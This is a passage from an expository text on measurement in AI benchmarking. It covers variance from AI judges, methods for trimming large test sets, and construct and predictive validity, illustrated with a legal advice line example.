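Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, deals with several sources of error at once. Researchers first run a pilot in which every judge scores every item under every prompt wording, several times. They then use a statistical model to divide the variance in the scores into a part for each source and each interaction, such as judges disagreeing about particular items. To predict the error of a planned test, researchers divide each part by the number of items, judges, prompts or runs over which the test would average it.

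Messing applied this to AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which AI judges decide whether models' responses are safe. The pilot used 141 responses and three judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between responses within a hazard category accounted for 20.8%. The wording of the grading prompt had almost no effect on its own, but judges reacted differently to it, which accounted for 12.4%.

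Unlimited items would remove only the two parts of the variance tied to individual responses. These make up 37.5% of the total, so the standard error would fall by about a fifth. Messing calculated that moving from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight runs with the same three judges would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only a further 5%.

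The result was the reverse on MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and all prompt-related components combined accounted for 2.7%. A plan that used its budget to run each question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as one that first added questions and then varied the prompt. Builders therefore need a pilot before applying a rule such as "add judges" or "add items" from one kind of test to another.

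An example by Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It concerns AI models grading short texts by language learners, and the data are simulated, so the figures say nothing about real models. True differences between the texts have a variance of 1.089. Four sources of error can change the order of the texts:

| Source | Variance | Shrinks with more |
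|---|---|---|
| Prompts rank the texts differently | 0.052 | prompts |
| Models rank the texts differently | 0.154 | models |
| Combinations of prompt and model rank them differently | 0.072 | prompts or models |
| Luck on each run | 0.108 | prompts, models or runs |

Reliability is the true variance divided by the sum of the true variance and the error variance. With one prompt, one model and one run, it is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74. Using five runs raises it only to 0.78, because extra runs reduce only the last source of error. Using two prompts with two models takes four calls instead of five and raises it to 0.88, because this reduces every source of error. Checking only whether repeated runs agree would give 0.93, which overstates the reliability.

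Which errors matter also depends on the decision. A judge who is harsh on everyone lowers the estimated share of callers who get acceptable advice. If the association only wants to know which of two systems is better, and the same judge grades both, the harshness cancels out, but any tendency to favour one system over the other remains.

### The ceiling set by AI judges

Miller's 2024 guide to error bars covers the noise from items and from the models' own answers, but leaves tests with AI judges open. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, extends the calculation to them, using 350,000 judgments. If nₛ systems take the same test and the same judges grade them, the reliability of the ranking with one judge and unlimited items approaches

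ceiling = S / (S + J)

where S is the variance of true differences between systems and J is the variance from judges favouring different systems. The number of items does not appear. With k judges, J becomes J / k, so adding judges raises the ceiling.

Anand had nine judges score responses from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, using items from three public benchmarks of open-ended requests. Fifty-nine systems, some of them duplicates, answered a fourth set of items, chosen because systems' scores on them differed widely. The table gives the ceiling for a single judge and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8, a conventional threshold, with 30 items and three runs.

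| Items from | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |
| Selected set | 0.929 | 1 | 0.746 | 2 |

The panel of nine includes a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate, so the six current judges better indicate what a builder would get today. Even with those six, the ceiling for a single judge on MT-Bench is 0.798, just short of 0.8, however many items it grades. At that ceiling, J is about a quarter of S, so adding a second judge would raise the ceiling to about 0.89.

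Improving the scoring instructions is an alternative to adding judges. Anand's instructions were generic, whereas MT-Bench's own instructions use a scale from 1 to 10 and include reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same systems, items and judges, switching to MT-Bench's instructions raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. The association could probably gain as much by giving its judge a model answer written by a lawyer for every item.

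Asking judges which of two responses is better, instead of asking for a score, nearly removed the ceiling by raising it to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1. However, this experiment had only 11 systems and four judges. Judges also favoured whichever response came first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often in first position than in second, so a builder has to run every comparison in both orders.

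A single judge may be unable to separate close competitors even when the ceiling is near 1. The systems in this experiment won between 10% and 87% of their comparisons, and almost any judge could rank systems that far apart. With one judge and 805 items, the smallest difference that would count as significant was 9.8 points. Unlimited items would lower it only to about 9.2, but adding a second judge lowered it to 7.1. Anand's threshold is 1.96 standard errors, so a true difference of that size would go undetected half the time. With one judge, a true difference would have to be about 14 points to be detected 80% of the time.

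Anand collected 53 published improvements in win rate, with a median of 7.0 points, and 37 of them fell below the one-judge threshold for a test of typical size. The threshold comes from one set of judges and items, so it may be too strict or too lenient for a given paper.

Adding judges also doesn't remove a preference that all the judges share. In Kishore's simulated example, every model gave longer texts higher marks than human graders did. This raised the measured reliability, because the calculation counted the shared preference as a true difference between texts. The models' average also agreed with the human graders at least as well as the humans agreed with each other. The bias was visible only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each text.

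## Cutting a large test set down to a small one

A finished benchmark costs money every time someone runs it. Developers may want to run dozens of benchmarks on every saved version of a model during training, and a single item can involve running code, a long conversation or many attempts at one problem. Many evaluators therefore use subset selection, which means choosing a few items from a large benchmark to predict the score or ranking that the full benchmark would give. Even a perfect prediction is affected by the full benchmark's wrong answer keys and gaps in coverage.

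### Random and stratified draws

The simplest method is to draw k of the N items at random and average the results. If a system's accuracy on the full benchmark is p, the typical distance between its score on the draw and its full score is

SE = √( p(1 − p)/k × (N − k)/(N − 1) )

The second factor falls to zero as k approaches N, because drawing every item reproduces the full score. Suppose the bar association has 1,000 legal questions and wants to run only 100. For a system that would score 80% on all 1,000, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points. Stratifying the draw by subject usually lowers the error a little and keeps small subjects in the test.

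Unlike random sampling, most methods for choosing a subset need earlier results from models. The evaluator collects item-by-item results from a group of source models, looks for patterns in them, and picks items that should predict the full score. As in adversarial collection, models' answers determine which items are kept, so the subset depends on which models the evaluator happened to have.

Anchor Points (Vivek et al., 2024) groups items that the source models tend to get right or wrong together. It keeps the most central item of each group and weights it by the group's size. If 120 of the 1,000 legal questions form one group, the question kept from that group counts for 12% of the score.

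### Finding the most informative item

Item response theory offers another way to choose. In the usual letters, the two-parameter model behind AdvScore gives each system an ability θ, and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a (how sharply success depends on ability). The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−a(θ − b)) )

A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The item's information about a system of ability θ is

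I(θ) = a² × P(1 − P)

An item is most informative when its result is hard to predict and its discrimination is high. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 / √(total information).

The table applies this to four invented legal items. The item on reasonable notice has low discrimination because good lawyers disagree about the answer.

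| Item | Difficulty b | Discrimination a | Chance of success at ability 1 | Information at ability 1 | Information at ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late rent | −1 | 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.0002 |
| Broken heating | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Visa deadline | 1.5 | 2 | 27% | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Reasonable notice | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The visa item is by far the most informative for a system of ability 1, even though the system will probably get it wrong. The heating item's difficulty matches the system's ability exactly, but its discrimination is half that of the visa item, and information grows with the square of discrimination.

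For a system of ability 4, the visa item is less informative than the vague one about reasonable notice, because a highly discriminating item provides a lot of information near its difficulty and very little far from it. The four items together provide 1.17 units of information at ability 1 and 0.11 at ability 4, so measuring the stronger system equally well would take about eleven times as many items like these.

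Two well-known methods build fixed subsets from this model. tinyBenchmarks, by Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), groups items with similar estimated parameters and keeps one from each group. It then uses those items to estimate a new system's ability, predicts the system's chance of success on each remaining item, and combines that prediction with a weighted average like the one in Anchor Points. metabench, by Kipnis and colleagues (2025), divides the range of abilities into bands, keeps the most informative item for each band, and predicts the full score by regression. metabench needs results from many source models to estimate the parameters well.

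Adaptive testing chooses different items for each system. The program starts with a guess about the system's ability, gives the system the most informative item at that ability, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats until it reaches the item limit. Suppose it starts at ability 0 and assumes abilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Of the four legal items, the late-rent item is the most informative at ability 0. If the system answers it correctly, the estimate rises to about 0.17 and the visa item comes next; if not, the estimate falls to −1 and the heating item comes next. Because strong systems receive harder items, the evaluator has to compare systems by estimated ability rather than by raw percentage correct.

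### The minimum detectable ability difference

Researchers often judge a subset by how well its ranking of many models correlates with the full test set's ranking. But a high correlation can come mostly from easy comparisons between very good and very bad models. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) instead asked how far apart two models must be in performance before a subset usually ranks them correctly.

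The minimum detectable ability difference is the smallest gap between two models' full scores at which the subset gives the better model the higher score at least 80% of the time. To find it, they grouped pairs of models by gap, in steps of half a point, and calculated how often the subset ordered the pairs in each group correctly. If a subset's minimum is 5 points, the subset will often misorder models 3 points apart.

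One study tested Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks, two other selection methods, and plain and stratified random sampling on four benchmarks, including MMLU and MMLU-Pro. For MMLU-Pro, the researchers used results from 470 models. In each of 50 trials, they split the benchmark in half, used up to 300 source models to select items from one half, and compared the remaining models.

With 10 items, no method could reliably rank models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, or less than 3 points apart on MMLU. Anchor Points did best at this size. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of at least 12.5 points with 10 items and random draws needed 20, but with 500 items both needed only 2. On the three larger benchmarks, random draws became competitive at around 250 items, which is often about how many it takes to rank models of similar ability.

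Anchor Points was the worst method at 1,000 items. Yauney and colleagues suspect this is because its groups became too uneven. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the groups contained a single item, while the largest 10% of groups contained half of all items, so a few results received much of the weight.

Small subsets do worst at comparing models with similar scores, a comparison that buyers and developers often care about. With 25 items, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to rank two models, but 51% of pairs among 32 models with 8 billion parameters were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. With 1,000 items, most methods could rank models 2 points apart, but 21% of the pairs were closer than that.

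The 80% standard is also much weaker than the previous section's standard for statistical significance. Ranking two systems correctly 80% of the time requires a true gap of only 0.84 standard errors, while an 80% chance of a significant result requires 2.80. On 250 random items, two systems whose results differ on 20% of the items need to be 2.4 points apart to meet the weaker standard and 7.9 to meet the stronger one. A subset can therefore rank two models correctly most of the time without providing strong evidence for the ranking.

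### Systems stronger than the source models

Selection methods assume that new systems will resemble the source models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) tests what happens when they do not. The paper's own method picks items one at a time, favouring those whose results track the full score without duplicating items already chosen. It then fits a regression to predict the full score from results on the chosen items and on pairs of them.

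The experiments used 30 source models and kept 10% of the items in each of seven benchmarks. In one experiment, the source models covered the same range of scores as the tested models. In another, the source models came from the bottom half of the ranking and the tested models from the top 30%. The table gives the typical error in the predicted score and the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order.

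| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | Pairs misordered, similar models | Pairs misordered, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues' regression | 1.9 points | 11.4 points | 8% | 24% |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.4 points | 4.3 points | 10% | 13% |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 points | 11.7 points | 13% | 16% |
| Random draw | 3.5 points | 3.8 points | 12% | 12% |
| Corrected random draw | 3.0 points | 3.6 points | 12% | 12% |

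The regression was the best method for models similar to the source models, but it misordered the most pairs among stronger models. Its error was still 8.6 points after the source models were extended to the bottom 70% of the ranking. The models' strength caused this error rather than their unfamiliarity, because the error stayed at 1.9 points for unseen model families whose scores fell in the usual range.

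Suppose, for example, that every source model solves 700 of the 1,000 legal questions, none solves another 100, and their results differ on the remaining 200. Only those 200 help to rank the source models, so a method that selects informative items takes its subset from them. Two new systems both solve all 900 questions that at least one source model solved, and one also solves half of the last 100, so their full scores are 90% and 95%. Both score 100% on the subset, which contains none of the questions that would separate them.

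The corrected random draw in the table is a method that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt proposed in 2025 for exactly this situation. The evaluator runs the new system on a random sample and fits a regression that predicts its result on an item from the source models' results on that item. The estimated full score is

sample score + (share of items not run) × (average prediction for items not run − average prediction for items run)

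Suppose a system scores 72% on 100 of the 1,000 questions. The regression predicts that the system would score 70% on those 100 and 66% on the other 900, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier than the rest. The estimate is 72 + 0.9 × (66 − 70) = 68.4%. Poor predictions add little error, because the sample is random and the formula uses only the difference between two averages. In Bowyer and colleagues' test, however, the correction was only slightly better than a plain random draw, and the two methods' confidence intervals overlapped on every measure.

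*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found a similar loss of information at the top of the ability range. It fitted a four-parameter version of the item response model to 12 models' results on 29,309 items. The share of items that provided almost no information was 44% at the median ability and 88% at the strongest model's ability. Part of this loss came from treating each item's estimated difficulty as exact. Averaging over the uncertainty in difficulty lowered the 88% to 6.5%.

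Neither version reliably beat random draws at recovering the full ranking, even with 1,000 items. That test favours random draws, because the full ranking came from the same fitted model that scored the subsets. It also involved only 12 models, several of them from 2023.

New frontier systems are the most likely to exceed every source model, and their developers and buyers usually want to know how much they have improved. The models that Yauney and colleagues used scored between 10% and 59% on MMLU-Pro, so even their results describe a range below the scores of current leading systems. If an evaluator trims a benchmark using last year's results, the subset will probably understate a large improvement.

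### Preserving one result and distorting another

A subset can rank models fairly well and still give misleading scores. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted item response models to about 100 language models' answers on two translated benchmarks, Global MMLU and MGSM (arithmetic word problems). They kept the most informative half of the items in each language and subject, then tested models they had left out of the fitting.

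On Global MMLU, selecting items with the two-parameter model raised the average score 10 points above the full-test score. A three-parameter model, which also allows for guessing, raised it by 18. Many of the most discriminating items were ones the tested models tended to get right, so these subsets were easier than the full test. Selecting by difficulty alone understated scores by about six points. Reporting the percentage correct on such a subset as the benchmark score will mislead readers, even if every model took the same items.

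Using discrimination to select items also hurt the rankings. The typical correlation with the ranking from the full test set was 0.83 for the two-parameter model, 0.69 for the three-parameter model and about 0.70 for a random half of the items. Selecting by difficulty alone gave 1.00, which could happen if nearly all the models had the same result on the items it dropped. On MGSM, every method did well, and so did random draws, at about 0.96.

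Estimates of discrimination had an average correlation of only about 0.10 between languages, compared with roughly 0.5 for difficulty. An item that separates strong from weak models in English may not do so in Swahili. Dhar and colleagues also tried the simplest alternative, which was to choose items by the share of models that solved them. When they reused that selection in another language, the rankings were about as accurate as when they selected by fitted difficulty.

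Many benchmarks also score each response in several ways, for example for accuracy and for style. *HoloCosm* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five selection methods with random draws on 15 benchmarks with 85 metrics in total. Each method chose 20% of the items to preserve one metric. On the other metrics of the same benchmark, the methods predicted scores less accurately than random draws in 70.5% to 97.7% of comparisons. Selecting for all the metrics at once lowered the average error by 35% relative to random draws, but it requires the evaluator to know in advance every metric that readers will care about.

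### Where trimming works

Bowyer and colleagues designed their method for developers who want to follow a model through training or compare small changes to it, not for scoring new frontier systems. In those settings the models stay within a familiar range, and a random draw would need nearly three times as many items to match the regression's 1.9-point error. Developers can still run the full benchmark before an important decision, in case the subset wrongly favours one saved version of a model. The method struggled with 15 source models but did well with 30.

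Adaptive testing has had its most striking results on safety benchmarks. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried it on six of them in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. In each trial they set aside ten models, estimated the item parameters from the others, and looked for the smallest subset of items whose ranking of the ten had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the ranking from the full benchmark.

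| Benchmark | All items | Items used | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench, six items replaced the full set of 5,694, a reduction of 99.9%, although random selection performed as well at around 50 items. The method first requires estimating the parameters, which took results from 72 models on every item, or about 410,000 responses. An evaluator who had to collect those responses would need to test about 72 more models before the smaller test set saved as many responses as the estimation used.

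Random draws did slightly better than adaptive testing on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench. Spagliardi and colleagues expected adaptive testing to help most where discrimination varies widely between items, but SafetyBench has some of the widest variation. They estimated its item parameters from only 19 models, so one possible explanation is that many of the high discrimination estimates were due to chance.

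They also argue that ability estimates separate models near the ceiling. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of this added separation is only a change of scale. Counting unsafe responses also clearly separates models with similar safety scores, since scores of 95.7% and 99.9% correspond to 43 unsafe responses and one.

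*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) offers evaluators with few source models a way to improve on random draws without predicting anything from past results. It shows that most random subsets give accurate scores but a few are badly off, usually because their items are too easy or too hard for every model. Testing more models doesn't average this error away, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Suppose the association draws 100 of its 1,000 questions, systems score about 80%, and the correlation between their results is 0.3. The average score of even a very large group of systems would then typically be off by 2.1 points, and by more than 4 points in one draw out of 20.

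To choose 100 questions with their method, BestRand, the association would draw a pool of 400 at random and run five systems on it. It would then draw 128 random subsets of 100 from the pool and keep the one on which the five systems' scores came closest to their scores on the whole pool. Comparing the subsets doesn't require running the systems again, because they have already answered every question in the pool.

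Ling and colleagues tested BestRand on 70 benchmarks. When they kept 20% of the items, the average error on the 44 text benchmarks fell from 2.11 points with random draws to 1.73 with BestRand. On ten benchmarks for AI agents, it fell from 3.65 to 3.14. These gains are modest, but they held when the tested models were newer than the source models used for selection, and when they were stronger (1.74 points, compared with 2.02 for random draws and 2.46 for tinyBenchmarks). The main comparison allowed every method only five source models, which favors BestRand. With hundreds of source models, the best of the other methods matched it.

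BestRand mainly helps with estimating absolute scores, such as the share of legal questions that a system would answer correctly. It helps less with comparing systems, because if a subset is 3 points too easy for every system, the error doesn't change the gaps between their scores.

### Choosing a method by purpose

The evidence suggests that an evaluator can use past results to select test items if the next system will resemble the source models, but should select them at random if it may not.

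| Purpose | Method |
|---|---|
| Tracking versions of one model during development | Regression on selected items, with occasional runs of the full benchmark |
| Roughly ranking many widely spaced models | Adaptive testing, if reliable item parameters already exist |
| Estimating an absolute score from a small subset | BestRand, or a stratified random draw |
| Comparing close competitors | The full benchmark, or a random draw of several hundred items or more |
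| Measuring a new frontier system | The full benchmark, or a random draw with or without Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's correction |
| Reporting on separate subjects | A stratified draw with a minimum number of items per subject |

Before relying on a selected subset, an evaluator can test it by choosing the items using only the weaker source models' results and checking whether the subset ranks the stronger models correctly. Bowyer and colleagues did this. The test requires no new runs if the full results already exist.

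### What happens to rare topics

Every method can lose rare topics. If ten of the association's 1,000 questions concern children's asylum claims, a random draw of 100 misses all ten 35% of the time, and a draw of 50 misses all ten 60% of the time. If a draw includes only one or two, they are too few to show how well a system handles the topic.

Selecting items for their information can remove an entire topic, even a large one. If every source model gives wrong advice on asylum claims, those questions don't help rank the models, and the method drops them. Spagliardi and colleagues discarded items on which all the source models behaved alike before they built their fixed subsets. That makes sense for ranking, but an item on which every model gives a dangerous answer may be the most important one in a safety test. AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, so a six-item test leaves at least 308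 of them unexamined.

Choosing items for variety can keep small topics represented, but it changes what the score means. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues, 2026) removes items with similar text, without using any model's answers. The method converts each item into an embedding, links pairs whose embeddings are close, and searches for the largest set of items with no links between them.

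This trimming cut a 1,000-item version of MMLU-Pro to 281 items. Mathematics fell from 12.5% of the test to 6.4%, while biology rose from 5.9% to 11.7% and health from 5.6% to 9.6%. Across four benchmarks, mild trimming of this kind removed 64% to 82% of the items, and the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 with the full ranking. Random samples of the same size matched the full ranking slightly better on average. Kjorvezir and colleagues also found that similarly worded items were not interchangeable, so removing a near-duplicate can still remove information about what a model can do.

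When the association has a list of subjects, it can keep more items from the small ones than a proportional cut would. Suppose it has to cut the advice line test from 300 items to 120. A proportional cut would leave 72 housing, 36 employment and 12 immigration items. For system A, which scores 95%, 70% and 30% on those subjects, the standard error would be 3.1 points overall and 13 points for immigration. If the association instead keeps 45 housing items, 45 employment items and all 30 immigration items, and weights the results by each subject's share of calls, the standard error falls to 2.9 points overall and 8.4 points for immigration.

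## Testing whether scores support the intended claim

Even if the bar association's advice line test follows its specification, the items might reward something other than legal ability, such as skill at multiple-choice tests.

Once several systems have taken the test, the association can look for convergent evidence (scores agree with other measures of the same ability) and discriminant evidence (scores agree less with measures of different abilities). Predictive evidence shows that scores predict how well systems perform in use.

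### Reading a table of correlations

Suppose 40 systems take a multiple-choice and a written version of a law test and a mathematics test. The table gives invented correlations between scores on the four tests.

| | Law, multiple choice | Law, written | Mathematics, multiple choice | Mathematics, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, multiple choice | 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Law, written | 0.75 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
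| Mathematics, multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Mathematics, written | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1 |

The multiple-choice law test correlates more strongly with the multiple-choice mathematics test (0.85) than with the other law test (0.75). The 0.75 looks like good convergent evidence only if the mathematics test is ignored. The multiple-choice law test's scores seem to depend more on format than on subject, so the association shouldn't treat them as a measure of legal ability. If the two correlations had been reversed, they would have supported the test.

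Real benchmarks show similar problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated only weakly. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same one. In some cases a shared format mattered more than a shared concept. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than on other bias tests. Companies often report this accuracy score as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

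A weak correlation between benchmarks may mean that one of them is bad, without showing which, or that their builders mean different things by "bias". Desai and colleagues therefore treat it as a reason to examine the benchmarks more closely.

Some discriminant checks need no correlations, because a system that lacks an ability should score badly on a test of it. Two such checks are hiding the question and running an agent that does nothing. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a review of AI agent benchmarks in which a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

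### Separating ability from model size

Larger models do better at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate. If r is the correlation between two tests, and s and t are their correlations with model size, the correlation that remains after removing the effect of size is

(r − st) / √( (1 − s²)(1 − t²) )

If every test in the table has a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of model size, controlling for size reduces the correlation between the two law tests from 0.75 to 0.31, and between the two multiple-choice tests from 0.85 to 0.58. In that case, most of the apparent agreement between the law tests comes from differences in model size.

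Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied a more elaborate version of this idea to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size.

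The starting point was a latent factor model, which explains many scores by a few unobserved abilities, called factors:

x = Lf + e

Here x is a list of one model's scores on the 19 tasks, and f is a shorter list of its abilities. The numbers in L, called loadings, measure how strongly each task depends on each ability, and e is the error specific to each task. If two tasks both measure mathematical reasoning, they should have high loadings on the same ability, and a history task should have a low loading on it.

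An ordinary model of this kind found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variation. Kearns suspected that this factor was mostly a proxy for size and made two changes. The first lets each ability depend on the number of parameters, so size is treated as a cause of ability rather than as an ability itself. The second replaces the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate and levels off near 100%.

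The revised model had three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the original dominant factor was illusory and attributes the change to the explicit treatment of size. But the S-shaped curve probably explains most of the change, because a version with the curve and no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Size also explained less than half of the variation in the original dominant factor. If larger models are more able in general, removing the effect of size also removes part of the ability that a builder wants to measure.

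Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task left out of the model. After learning from the lowest 80% of scores on that task, the revised model predicted the top 20% with an average squared error of 1.16. A rival method without an error term averaged 1.47, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one task. Predictions from size alone were worse than the revised model's on all 19 tasks, with an average error of 3.56. Benchmark scores therefore contain useful information that size doesn't, but the study doesn't establish which set of abilities explains them.

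### What MMLU's total score measures

A total score makes most sense if the questions measure one ability, or several correlated ones. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) tested this using 1,000 open models' answers to all 14,042 MMLU questions. They estimated each question's difficulty with item response theory and divided the questions into STEM and non-STEM.

The correlation between the models' abilities in the two parts was 0.965, which is measurably below 1 but high enough for the total to summarize most of these models well. One exception was Qwen2-72B, which was much stronger in STEM than elsewhere. Because 78% of the items are outside STEM, such a model's strength raises its total only a little.

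Paquin and Jain also looked for the causes of difficulty. They measured nine features of each question's text, including the length of its chain of logical operations and the rarity of its words. These explained about 7% of the variation in difficulty among STEM items and 4% among the others. The share of named people, places and other entities was the only feature whose effect clearly differed between the two groups. STEM questions with a higher share were harder, but it made no difference in the other questions. Wrong answer keys also added to measured difficulty, since items that an earlier audit had flagged as faulty were much harder than the rest.

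The paper's abstract says that MMLU's total score mainly reflects fact retrieval rather than reasoning. The evidence for this is weak. STEM subjects are a poor stand-in for reasoning, because college biology requires a lot of recall and formal logic is classed as non-STEM. The text features also explain too little of the difficulty to show which abilities the items require.

The practical harm of using the total is also not entirely clear. Of the 50 models with the highest totals, 11 (22%) were not among the 50 best in STEM. But when Paquin and Jain picked 19 subjects at random, the same number as in STEM, the typical mismatch was 22.4%, so almost any group of subjects that size would have produced a similar result. Someone choosing a model for engineering should look at its engineering score, but that is true of any narrow use.

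### Items that favour one model family

An item shows differential item functioning if systems of equal overall ability, but from different groups, have different chances of solving it. To detect it, an evaluator can sort models into bands of similar ability and compare the groups within each band. Suppose that in one band, 12 of 20 models from the Llama family solve an item, compared with 4 of 10 from another family. The odds of success are 12 to 8 for Llama and 4 to 6 for the other family, so the odds ratio is 1.5 / 0.67 = 2.25. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines all the bands into one ratio:

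odds ratio = sum of (ad / n) / sum of (bc / n)

In each band, a and b are the numbers of Llama models that succeed and fail, c and d are the corresponding numbers for the other family, and n is the total. A ratio of 1 means the item favours neither family.

Paquin and Jain compared Llama with three other families of open models, using ten ability bands. They found moderate or large differences from Llama on 42.9% of MMLU items for Mixtral, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. These shares were about seven percentage points higher for STEM items than for other items.

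These figures don't mean that over 40% of the items are unfair, because a family may do better on an item when its training data covered that topic well, which is a real strength. The 1,000 models also represent only 50 combinations of family and size, and many are variants of one another, so one base model's quirk can appear many times and look like a trait of the whole family. One way to check the effects is to estimate them separately in two halves of the data, with different model owners in each, as *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) does. If the effects were noise, only about a fifth of the items in the top 20% by effect size in one half would also be in the top 20% in the other.

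On a large test, items that favour one model family partly cancel out those that favour another, but this is less reliable on a small test. If 30 immigration items happen to include 20 that favour one vendor's models, those models will look better at immigration law than they are.

The groups can also be languages. Dhar and colleagues adjusted for overall ability and found that 31.8% of items in translated versions of MMLU differed significantly in difficulty from the English version. The share was 69% for Swahili. A builder who translates a test therefore needs to check the items again in the new language.

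### Predicting performance in use

To gather predictive evidence, the association could have several systems draft answers to 200 new calls while its advisers continue to give the actual advice. Lawyers would grade the drafts without knowing which system wrote them. The association should check whether each system's score on the calls matches its test score, as well as whether the systems rank in the same order. If every system scored 15 points lower on the calls than on the test, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, but the claim that a test score of 80% means 80% of callers get a correct answer would be false.

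Simulated callers would be cheaper but less convincing. According to Caban, shopping assistants' success rates in one experiment varied by up to nine points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations also underestimated how well the assistants did with real people on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

Good benchmark results don't guarantee good results in use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, in which systems with strong benchmark scores often weren't reliably useful. The cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common such failures are. Repairing a benchmark also doesn't necessarily make it a better predictor. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether commonsense benchmarks predict performance on tasks that depend on context and implied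 meaning, after controlling for model size, family and scores on other kinds of benchmark. The benchmarks predicted performance unevenly, and reworked versions were not much better at it than the originals.

### Audio benchmarks and user satisfaction

In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) compared benchmark scores with people's satisfaction. They ran 18 audio models on 15,964 items from five benchmarks. They then recruited 776 people in the United States, each of whom talked to one of seven models for ten minutes and rated it from 1 to 6.

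Scores on the full benchmark had a correlation of 0.85 with average satisfaction, but there were still substantial mismatches. GPT-4o-mini, connected to separate speech software, ranked fifth of the seven on the benchmark but third with users. The most common complaint in written feedback was robotic speech, which appeared in 43% of the 621 dissatisfied comments, compared with 9% for poor speech recognition. The benchmarks, however, mostly tested whether answers were correct.

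Gan and colleagues then used regression to learn item weights for predicting satisfaction. With 100 items chosen for variety in sound, meaning and model results, the predictions had a correlation of 0.978 with actual ratings, compared with 0.949 with all 15,964 items. The researchers attribute the difference to uninformative items, which make it harder to learn good weights.

Both correlations probably overstate how well the regression predicts ratings for new models. In each trial, it was fitted to the ratings of six models and then predicted the ratings of all seven, including those six. Gan and colleagues acknowledge this and report a fairer test in an appendix. For each of the 21 possible pairs of models, they fitted the regression to the other five and used it to predict which model in the pair people preferred.

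| Items | Pairs ranked correctly, learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly, original scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen items | 88.3% | 82.8% |
| 100 random items | 75.7% | 83.0% |
| All 15,964 items | 85.7% | 81.0% |

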